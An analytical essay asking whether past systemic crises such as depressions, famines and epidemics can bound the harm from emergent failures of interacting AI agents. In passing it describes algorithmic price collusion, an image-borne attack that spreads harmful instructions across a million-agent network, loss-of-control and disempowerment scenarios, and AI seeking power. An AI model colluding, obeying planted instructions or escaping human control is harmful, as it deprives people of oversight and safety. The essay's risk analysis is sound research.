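# Whether historical systemic crises can bound the harm from emergent AI agent failures

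## The argument that past crises limit the harm, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, trading or sending messages. Companies and individuals now use many agents in the same markets and networks, where the agents react to one another as well as to people. These agents can fail collectively even if each one works as its owner intended. People have long produced failures of this kind, such as bank panics, depressions, blackouts, and famines in which food existed but the poor could not afford it. Historians and economists have estimated the deaths and lost output from many of these episodes. The question is whether that record puts a ceiling on the harm that collective failures of AI agents could do, and if so, what kind.

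A harmless case from 2011 shows how such a failure comes about. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other's price, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one seller's program always lists the book at 1% below the competitor's price, while the other seller's program lists it at 25% above. Either rule could make commercial sense alone, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round. A $50 book then passes $24 million in the 62nd round, without either program malfunctioning or anyone choosing the price.

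### Terms

An emergent failure is harm that many agents produce by interacting and that no single agent intended or caused alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "emergent" similarly, for system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components. Its example of a serious case is a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run power grid that blacks out a wide area. The term excludes deliberate attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. This spread resembles an emergent failure but doesn't count as one, because somebody has to plant the image.

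A systemic crisis is a failure that spreads through a whole system, such as finance, power or food supply, and disables much of it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea to studies of the 1930s bank runs, in which local failures set off others across the financial system, and to later definitions that stress successive losses along a chain of institutions. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each makes others more likely. Cascades spread through coupling, a standing dependence by which failure in one part of a system, or in one sector, causes failure in another. For example, card payments depend on electricity, so a blackout can stop shops from selling food they have on the shelves.

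Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. They call it miscoordination when agents share a goal but cannot align their behaviour. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. Although each copy had learned a sound rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

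They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with differing goals that could be changed to benefit at least one of them without making the others worse off. Overfishing is the classic example, and language models also overuse shared resources. A 2024 benchmark tested 15 models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in markets with two competitors adoption raised margins by 28%, apparently because the algorithms learned not to undercut each other.

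The classification covers more than emergent failure, since an agent in a conflict may well intend the damage it does. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may lead to worse outcomes when agents are more capable. Limits drawn from past crises may therefore not apply to new agents.

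### The premises

The upper-bound argument is the claim that emergent AI agent failures will do no more harm than the worst comparable crises of the past. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Emergent failures among AI agents are the same kind of event as past systemic crises.
2. The historical record contains the worst event of that kind, or nearly the worst.
3. Nothing about AI agents makes events of that kind more harmful.
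4. So the record limits the harm that emergent AI agent failures can do.

The claim that these are events of one kind depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency or size of a future event. Testing the claim requires choosing a measure of harm and then asking which past events belong in the set. Darius and colleagues hold that systemic risks depend on their domain. They suspect that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse occurs in no other domain, though pandemics and computer viruses may share a pattern. If they are right, a banking panic is weak evidence about a failing power grid, and depressions, blackouts and famines may not form a single kind even before AI is considered. Hacker and colleagues add that financial markets operate within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, while AI systems are more opaque and feed back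 on themselves more.

The premise about the record is ambiguous, because the worst crisis that has happened may be much milder than the worst that could have happened, and the conclusion depends on what could have happened. Let *M* be the harm of the worst recorded crisis, *S* the largest harm that a crisis among people could do, and *A* the largest harm that an emergent failure among AI agents could do. The premise about the record must establish that *S* ≤ *cM*, where *c* is some stated factor not far above 1. The premise that AI agents add nothing means that *A* ≤ *S*. Both are needed to conclude that *A* ≤ *cM*. The fact that no recorded crisis was worse than *M* doesn't limit *S*, because *M* is by definition the harm of the worst recorded crisis. Testing the premise about the record requires correcting for crises that left no record and estimating how much larger than *M* the harm could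 be.

The rest of the argument depends mostly on the premise that AI agents make nothing worse. Testing it requires asking what stopped past cascades, how much people reduced the harm by adapting, what happens when agents are faster and more alike than people, and how failures spread between sectors. Hammond and colleagues give specific reasons for concern. Software is easy to copy, so networks of agents may be larger than networks of people. Agents also act faster and may be more densely connected, and if a few underlying models power most of them, their errors will tend to coincide.

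The argument needs all three premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each gives only weak support for the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 51% chance to all three. If a premise fails, past crises are no longer a reason to expect the harm to stay below the old record, but it may still do so, and a worse catastrophe is therefore not 49% likely on these figures.

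### Three kinds of bound

"Limits", in the conclusion, could mean three things, and household water damage has an example of each.

A hard bound is a level that the harm cannot exceed. For example, an aquarium that holds 100 litres can spill at most 100 litres onto the carpet. This bound follows from the size of the tank, so we can know it without studying past spills.

A probabilistic bound is a level that the harm has at most a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. For example, a river may have a 1% chance of rising above a certain height in any given year. The period matters as much as the percentage, because the chance that the river rises above that height at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

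A conditional bound is a limit that holds only while named conditions hold. For example, a bathtub with an overflow drain won't spill as long as the drain is clear and the tap runs no faster than the water can drain.

Evidence for one kind of bound does not establish another. A century of river levels supports a probabilistic bound, but it cannot show that the river is unable to rise higher, and the record stops being useful if someone paves over the hills upstream. A lifetime of baths without a spill supports a conditional bound, but it does not show what would happen if someone filled the tub with a fire hose. Turning a conditional bound into a probabilistic one also requires the chance that the conditions fail. Suppose that harm has a 1% chance per decade of exceeding some level while people can still intervene, and that there is a 5% chance per decade that they lose the ability to. The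 overall chance could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5%, which crises in which people could intervene do not help estimate.

The only obvious hard bound on deaths is the number of people alive, roughly eight billion. That bound doesn't come from past crises, and it is too high to be reassuring. The upper-bound argument is worth discussing only if the bound is probabilistic or conditional.

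### The argument at its strongest

In this form, the argument has considerable merit, because an emergent failure has no goal of continuing. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another's sales. Hammond and colleagues note that later research found the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. A temporary halt in trading interrupted the loop of sales. Nothing in the algorithms aimed to keep the crash going, whereas a hostile agent might have prepared for the halt. A cascade runs until it meets a stopping mechanism, which is anything that ends it, such as exhausted fuel, a gap in the network or a pause.

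People have also come through every past crisis, and have often made the system sturdier afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) point out that the flash crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers, which pause a market automatically. In a follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe how the early internet withstood worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, rewards for reporting bugs and better patching, without restricting access to computers. They concede that the transition was not smooth, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Worms are attacks, so the example is more relevant to human adaptation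 in general than to emergent failure. The claim that every crisis ended is also subject to survivorship bias, because a crisis that nobody survived would have left nobody to record it.

A defender can add that claims of novelty are easy to make. Every general-purpose technology struck somebody as unprecedented, and if newness were enough to set the record aside, nobody could ever forecast from history. On this view, anyone who thinks AI agents are different should name the difference and show that it raises the harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose view the follow-up reports and disputes, calls AI "abnormal" because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. He may be right, but this doesn't indicate how much worse than a depression things could get. Hammond and colleagues list differences that researchers can measure, namely speed, density and shared models. The defender's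 objection therefore counts against the vague worry that AI is new, but not against the worry about these specific differences.

The four-line argument above is a reconstruction, and *AI as Normal Technology* comes close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet and expect its effects on society to be continuous with theirs. Electric generators did not raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace, slowly enough for institutions to adjust. They judge its systemic risks "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious. But the systemic risks they list are mostly slow, such as growing inequality and the erosion of trust, and they leave out military AI. They also grant that an agent in control of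 almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, and propose decentralisation as the remedy.

They also reject the method, which is a bigger problem for a defender of the bound. In their view, a grounded probability needs either a reference class of similar past events or a precise model, and AI risk has neither. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns institutions against the "false comfort of prediction". So although their position is the nearest to the upper-bound argument, they accept that AI is continuous with earlier technologies without accepting that history sets an upper limit on its harm. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because they use history to judge how fast a technology spreads and how institutions respond, whereas a bound needs history to supply the sizes of disasters. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*,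 disputes the continuity as well, objecting that gradual impacts do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically right, since a slow rise can still end higher than any before it.

The main opposing position is that collective processes with no single culprit could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that pressures such as economic competition can keep a harmful process going whichever agents carry out its steps, even if the process has no goal of its own. One reviewer in the comments, who otherwise ranks the post among the most important on the subject, replies that its stories assume too efficient an economy, because large firms can stay inefficient for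 a long time and customers push back. Those frictions would slow such a process, but they would support a limit on the harm only if they stopped it.

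## Choosing what to measure: output, deaths or recovery

A claim that AI agent failures will do no more harm than the worst past crisis is incomplete without a measure of harm. The crisis that destroyed the most output, the one that killed the most people and the one that was hardest to recover from may all be different. A limit on lost output based on past depressions therefore doesn't limit deaths.

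### Four measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. The peak-to-trough fall is the percentage by which GDP drops from its high point before a crisis to its low point afterwards. It is easy to calculate but doesn't reflect how long the slump lasts. Cumulative loss against trend does, because it adds up each year's gap between actual output and what the economy would have produced if it had kept growing as before. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected without the crisis. Persistence is how hard the harm is to reverse.

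Even the two output measures can give very different figures. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reviewed studies of banking crises in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010) and found a median peak-to-trough fall of 9% of GDP. The median cumulative loss was 19% of a year's GDP in studies that assumed the damage was temporary, and 158% in studies that allowed it to be permanent.

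A permanent loss, however small, adds up to infinity unless later years count for less than earlier ones. Economists therefore discount future losses, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Compare two crises in an economy that would otherwise have stayed the same size:

- A loss of 10% of output for five years comes to 5 × 10%, or half a year's output. Discounted at 3% a year, it comes to 46% of a year's output.
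- A permanent loss of 2%, discounted at 3%, comes to 2% ÷ 3%, or about two thirds of a year's output.

The permanent loss is larger, although its peak-to-trough fall is only a fifth as deep. But at the 5% discount rate the Basel Committee used, the slump is slightly worse, at 43% of a year's output compared with 40% for the permanent loss. The two are equal at a rate of about 4.6%. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, the permanent loss discounted at 3% comes to about two years' output. People who agree on the facts of a crisis can therefore disagree about whether it was worse than any before it, because they assume different discount or growth rates.

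### Output and deaths in the Great Depression

The Great Depression is the standard example of an economic disaster, and in the United States output and deaths moved in opposite directions. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) gives annual changes in real GDP of −9.0%, −6.5%, −14.0% and −1.4% for 1930 to 1933. These are changes in the logarithm of GDP, and their sum corresponds to a total fall of about 27%. By the end of 1933 the country had lost about three quarters of a year's output relative to its 1929 level, and just over a year's relative to growth of 3% a year. Unemployment peaked at 22.9%.

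Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose during the Great Depression, from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933. Mortality fell at almost all ages, and non-white men gained about eight years of life expectancy. Of six causes that accounted for roughly two thirds of deaths, only suicide became more common, and it made up less than 2% of all deaths. Starting in 1929 exaggerates the gain, because life expectancy had dropped in 1928 and 1929. But over the whole period from 1920 to 1940, each extra percentage point of economic growth was still associated with a gain in life expectancy that was 0.2 years smaller. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux suggest that booms kill people through traffic and industrial accidents, pollution, overwork, smoking and drinking.

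It is less clear whether the Depression itself saved lives. *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes a later study of American cities that used bank failures to measure how severe the slump was. More bank failures were associated with more suicides and fewer road deaths, but had no significant effect on 30 other causes of death. Whether or not the Depression was the cause, urban mortality fell during it, so output collapsed without a general rise in deaths.

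The recession of 2007–09 had a similar result. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, estimate that a rise in unemployment as large as the recession's cut yearly American mortality by 2.3% for at least ten years, partly through cleaner air. They compared harder-hit areas with others, so they would have missed any effect that the whole country shared. When they asked more than 300 experts how the recession had affected mortality, half predicted a rise and 27% predicted a fall.

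Economic crises can still be dangerous. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years that associated small recessions with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality. Market famines and the post-Soviet collapse were also deadly. Anyone setting a bound therefore cannot infer the number of deaths, or even whether deaths rose, from the fall in output.

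### What output figures leave out

GDP weights people by what they produce and spend, so the deaths of poor people barely reduce it. If a crisis killed 10 million people who each produced $500 worth of goods a year, world output would fall by $5 billion, or 0.0045% of about $111 trillion. A mild recession that killed nobody but cut world output by 1% would count as a loss more than 200 times as large.

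GDP can also rise while people suffer. American mortality peaked in 1936, when the economy was growing by around 10% a year. Spending on treatment also counts as output. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety lab Apollo Research, put prices on 12 imagined AI disasters. In one, they assume that an AI email assistant gradually makes people more distrustful and that 2.74 million more American adults develop an anxiety disorder. They price this harm at $6.3 billion a year, the cost of those adults' medical care. That care would add to GDP, which would not record the anxiety itself.

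GDP also does not depend on who controls the output. Companies run by AI agents could produce more than ever even after people had lost the power to overrule them.

### Putting a price on deaths

One way to count both deaths and lost output is to convert the deaths into money and add the two. Economists use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $97 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends this value, in 2017 dollars, according to *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019). At that value, a million American deaths cost $9.7 trillion, not including lost output.

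The conversion works for a new guard rail or a limit on air pollution, where each person's risk is small. Martin and Pindyck caution that people would pay far more to avoid certain death, and that adding the values across a population doesn't give a sensible total. The average American consumed about $41,000 worth of goods and services in 2017, so $9.7 million is nearly 240 years of consumption. At such a rate, the total for everyone in a country can easily exceed the discounted value of the country's next 40 years of output. The value also rises with income, so if each country uses its own, poor people's deaths again count for less.

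A single worldwide price per life avoids that problem, but someone has to choose it. Stix and colleagues use $50,000, taken from a 2004 book by the legal scholar Richard Posner. The American figure is almost 200 times higher. They price a pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity, or 2 billion people, at $100 trillion, about 90% of a year's world output. That is about the same as the economist Andrew Haldane's lowest estimate of the cumulative cost of the 2007–09 financial crisis. His estimates range from 90% to 350% of a year's world output, according to BIS's *The long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2015). For human extinction, Stix and colleagues average a figure of Posner's with the world's total wealth and get $543.5 trillion. That is 4.9 years' world output, or 1.4 times Haldane's highest estimate for the financial crisis.

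A higher price per life would widen the gap, and so would treating extinction as a permanent loss of all output, which is equivalent to losing 20 years of output at a 5% discount rate. But any such total is finite, so a large enough loss of income can match it. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether it represents deaths or lost income.

### The case for output

Output still has advantages. Estimating how often large crises happen requires many cases measured in the same way, and GDP provides them. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, in countries at every level of income. Laeven and Valencia express output losses on a common scale, which lets them compare countries. They find that rich countries tend to have longer crises and larger losses. Rejecting output measures altogether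 would mean giving up most of this evidence.

Output is also related to wellbeing over the long run. Finkelstein and colleagues note that people with higher incomes live longer, both within and between countries, although the evidence that income causes this is limited and mixed. Stix and colleagues defend economic cost as a stand-in for harm, arguing that a disaster usually costs more when it affects more people, affects them more severely or lasts longer. They cite studies of blackouts, wars, pandemics and hurricanes. Their argument is a good reason to use output to rank two blackouts in the same country, but a much weaker reason to use it to compare a banking crisis with a famine, because the ratio of deaths to lost income can differ greatly.

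### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues also offer a scale that accounts for recovery. They developed it for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop AI systems. Loss of control is a broad enough concept to cover emergent failures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, includes a case in which many agents competing for resources drain the supply of energy or financial liquidity before people can intervene.

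The scale combines severity, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, with persistence, which here means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It has three levels:

| Level | Definition | Example and its estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database (no estimate) |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | A slump on the scale of the Great Depression ($16.7 trillion); a pandemic that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people ($120 trillion) |
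| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | Human extinction ($543.5 trillion) |

The worst past economic crises went no higher than the Bounded level. The $16.7 trillion figure comes from applying the 15% fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to today's economy. It is the estimated cost of a scenario in which people struggle to agree on how to shut down a network of automated companies. Stix and colleagues call the estimate extremely conservative because the scenario involves decades of dislocation.

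Even if the upper-bound argument showed that AI agent failures would stay within the Bounded level, that would be little comfort. The level runs from $1.4 billion to the edge of extinction, a range of several hundred thousand to one. It includes a pandemic that kills more than 2 billion people, because people can eventually stop the pandemic, although they cannot bring back the dead. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence in their sense is therefore narrower than irreversibility, and an assessor needs to consider both.

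Another weakness of the scale is that the report uses the same economic estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the scale can't represent a harm that is modest at any one time but permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes one possible example, in which people come to depend on AI systems and gradually lose influence over the institutions that govern them, with no single event marking the loss. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. They acknowledge that economic cost may not be the perfect measure and suggest that later work could use health or wellbeing.

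### Separate bounds

Laws and company policies list deaths and money side by side, with no agreed exchange rate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites New York's RAISE Act, which sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. If the two are equally bad, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies roughly $100 million per casualty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level of the severity scale starts at a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The people who wrote these thresholds probably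 had no exchange rate in mind, but anyone who combines deaths and money into one bound has to pick one, and the rates implied here differ by a factor of about a thousand.

Death tolls can't measure irreversibility either, because people could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes that includes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argues that mortality alone can't measure how bad they are.

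An assessor should therefore state separate bounds for output, deaths and irreversibility. For output, the assessor should give the measure, the period and, if the loss is cumulative, the discount rate. The bound on deaths needs its own set of past crises, because the American experience of the Great Depression alone would suggest that a catastrophic slump causes no excess deaths. For irreversibility, people recovered from every crisis in the economic record, so there is no worst case to multiply by a safety factor. The assessor can state that bound only as a probability, and has to say what recovery would require, such as people who can still shut the agents down and run essential services without them.

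## Choosing which past failures to compare

A bound on deaths depends on which past crises it is based on, and that choice can matter more than any calculation that follows. If AI agents that trade food set off a cascade, the event would be a market failure, a software failure and a food crisis at once. Past crises of these three kinds have killed very different numbers of people.

One event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data alone do not settle which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that people who define probability as a degree of belief face a version of the problem, as do those who define it as a frequency.

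Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them paid. The crowd includes 10 former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. But Alfred must have paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers, one more than the total, so one payer must be in both groups. This fact about how the groups overlap overrides all three frequencies. With AI agents, knowledge of how failures spread would have to override the frequencies of past failures in the same way.

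Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions by the same method. If two models disagree about thousands of hospital patients, researchers can use the patients' outcomes to correct at least one of the models. A single prediction can't be checked this way. Small failures among AI agents may become common enough to show which past events are the best guide to them, but that wouldn't show which are the best guide to a failure that kills millions.

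Forecasters nonetheless do well by starting from base rates, the frequencies of outcomes in a reference class. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked about similar projects, one colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Their own project took eight years. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class also worked better than a few familiar analogies in private-equity investment.

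However, curriculum projects and investments are numerous and fairly alike. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecast based on past events is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced them and the one that will produce the new event. They conclude that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Their objection is strong against a numerical forecast of extinction but weaker for an emergent failure in a stock market or a power grid, where much of the system is the same as before and the main change is in who operates it.

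### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counted the deadliest events in history. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, then divided each death toll by world population at the start of the event. He left out technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people, and genocides because the war tolls already included them.

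Steinhardt counts an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity, which would be about 8 million people today. He found 85 catastrophes, of which 33 were wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. The total counts the Taiping Rebellion twice, as a war and as a famine. Eight of the famines, five of the wars and four of the epidemics also meet a stricter definition, because they killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade.

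The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of event, even famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects reporting bias, with many earlier events missing from the record, so he calculates rates only from 1500. Since then there have been 51 catastrophes, or about one a decade. Eleven were strict catastrophes, or about 2% a year.

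Steinhardt found that, among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as common. This gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity. At that rate only about one would have occurred since 1500, so the figure depends more on the fitted pattern than on a count. For events that kill 0.1%, the pattern predicts a rate of 20% a year, but the observed rate is 8%, perhaps because records omit many of them.

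Over 25 years, these rates imply a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, of at least one event that kills 1% of humanity (80 million people today). The chance of one that kills 10% (800 million) is about 5%. These probabilistic bounds cover catastrophes of all kinds and are much less comforting than the American death rate in the Great Depression.

The estimated rate of failures also depends on the period chosen. Steinhardt's statistical tests found no clear change in the rate between 1500 and 1900. But his list has nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the 20th century, and one of each in the second half. Using only the first half gives a rate five times as high as using only the second. Steinhardt attributes the decline in famines to better food production and storage, which he hopes will last. He thinks wars probably became rarer because of American dominance,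 which may be ending.

### What the count implies about technology

Steinhardt draws two conclusions that point in opposite directions. The first is that a technology is not much more dangerous than the base rate suggests just because it is new. People have developed many technologies, and none has directly caused a catastrophe by his definition.

Steinhardt's count supports the upper-bound argument, but less strongly than it seems to. Suppose history offers 100 technologies comparable to AI. Even if each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of seeing none. The record is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 3% per technology. The count also understates technology's role, because it classes deaths from machine guns and bombers as war deaths. This makes it better evidence about technology that fails by accident than about technology that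 people use to kill. It is still relevant here because emergent failures are closer to accidents.

Steinhardt also concludes that AI shares properties with the things that caused past catastrophes. To do global harm, something must either start at a global scale, as a change in climate does, or have a way of reaching it. Pathogens and invasive species reach it by copying themselves and adapting, while armies and empires reach it through coordination. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. He estimates that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within 25 years. That addition is his personal judgement and does not come from the dataset.

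Only part of the second conclusion applies to emergent failures. Steinhardt also worries that AI systems may seek power, but the definition of emergent failures excludes deliberate seizures of power. Copying and adaptation are still relevant. Agents can operate at global scale from the start without copying themselves, because companies install the same agent in thousands of businesses.

Steinhardt's study of extinctions suggests another property to look for, since a process is more dangerous if it can continue without its victims. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of all kinds of mammals died out, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. He follows a review that attributes the extinctions mostly to people and partly to climate change. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become scarce. People were an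 exception because they reached places where animals had no defences against them, and they could eat something else when one species ran low. Similarly, AI agents that trade mainly with one another might carry on after their human customers have dropped out, whereas a bank run ends when no depositors are left to run.

### Eight candidate classes

Four causal features follow from this discussion:

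- **Copying:** the thing that does the harm can multiply.
- **Speed:** the failure spreads faster than people can respond.
- **Adaptation:** the participants change their behaviour, or evolve, in response to events.
- **Independence:** the process continues if people stop taking part.

Populations of AI agents can have all four features, although they still depend on people for electricity and hardware. The table lists which of these features each class of past event shares. The death tolls are common estimates, and those for older events are rough. The last column scales each death toll in proportion to a world population of 8 billion.

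| Class | Worst case | Emergent? | Shared features | Deaths at today's population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crashes | United States, 2010: $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes | Yes | Speed, independence | None known |
| Software outages and worms | NotPetya worm, 2017: about $10 billion of damage | No, an attack | Copying, speed, independence | Few or none confirmed |
| Banking crises | Great Depression: world output down 15% | Yes | Adaptation | No general rise in the United States |
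| Blackouts | Texas, 2021: 246 deaths by the state's count | Partly | Speed, independence | About 250 |
| Market famines | Bengal, 1943: 2 to 3 million deaths | Largely | Adaptation | 7 to 10 million |
| Wars | Second World War: 70 to 85 million deaths | Mostly not | Adaptation | 240 to 300 million |
| Epidemics | Black Death: at least 75 million deaths, about a sixth of humanity | Yes, if natural | Copying, adaptation | At least 1.3 billion |
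| Invasive species | Extinction of native species | Usually | Copying, adaptation, independence | 8 billion, if taken literally |

Blackouts are marked "partly" because a winter storm started the Texas crisis, but power cuts then disabled equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. The largest software outage comparable in scale to NotPetya wasn't emergent either. It happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out one faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers.

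Comparing agent failures to market famines instead of blackouts raises the worst case from about 250 deaths to as many as 10 million, an increase of between four and five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Comparing them to epidemics adds two more. The whole range, from blackouts to extinction, covers seven and a half. Any plausible correction for better records or faster agents would probably matter less than the choice of comparison.

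How broadly each class is defined also matters. Hurricane Maria killed about 3,000 people in Puerto Rico in 2017, many of them during a power cut that lasted for months. Counting it as a blackout would raise the blackout entry about twelvefold, though the storm destroyed the power lines directly, with no cascade needed. If "market famines" were widened to "famines", the worst case would include the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed perhaps 15 to 45 million people, largely because of state policy. That is equivalent to 40 to 120 million at today's population.

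Some of the eight are too unlike AI agents, or include too few cases, to be reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which needs fewer cases and less resemblance. Invasive species are an analogy on this view. The victims are other animals, and nobody can convert the loss of Guam's forest birds into a human death toll. The analogy can still suggest mechanisms to look for, and it shows, as the economic record can't, that some harms are irreversible.

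### Whether wars and epidemics belong

Someone arguing for a low bound will want to exclude wars and epidemics on the grounds that they are not emergent. Excluding them needs a strong justification, because it would remove the two deadliest classes of human catastrophe.

Natural epidemics belong in the comparison. Millions of people spread the plague by trading, travelling and fleeing, and hardly any of them meant to, so it fits the definition of an emergent failure. The bacterium came from outside the human system, but nearly every cascade has some outside trigger. A rule that excluded the plague for that reason would also exclude bank panics that began with a bad harvest and blackouts that began with a storm. The definition does exclude a deliberately released pathogen, for the same reason that it excludes a planted computer virus.

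The case for excluding wars is better, because soldiers and governments intend to kill. Intent also affects the size of the harm, since an enemy, unlike a cascade, works around whatever might stop the killing. So there is a causal reason to exclude wars, not just their high death tolls. But this reason doesn't apply to every death in a war. Steinhardt notes that drought, famine and disease caused many of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, and that disease killed most of the people who died in the European colonisation of the Americas. Some historians also see the outbreak of war in 1914 as an escalation that no government wanted in that form, though others blame particular governments. Deaths from unintended escalation, and from the hunger and disease that follow, belong in the comparison even if battlefield deaths don't. Excluding wars because they are deliberate also means excluding computer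 worms.

Leaving out wars and epidemics changes the worst case much more than the frequency. If Steinhardt's 17 strict catastrophes are typical of those since 1500, the rate falls from about 2% a year to about 1%, because famines make up nearly half the list. Putting epidemics back raises the rate to about 1.5%, but it also makes the worst case the Black Death again, which was more than a hundred times as deadly as the Bengal famine relative to population.

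### How to rig the choice

Someone who wants a low bound can choose "failures of automated systems", which sounds natural and includes flash crashes, blackouts and software outages. Almost nobody died in these, partly because engineers and regulators had built in ways to stop them. The class is also young. Automated trading, for example, has a short record, and its worst day so far may be a poor guide to its worst possible day. Green and Armstrong describe the same problem with an oil refinery in Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, although critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

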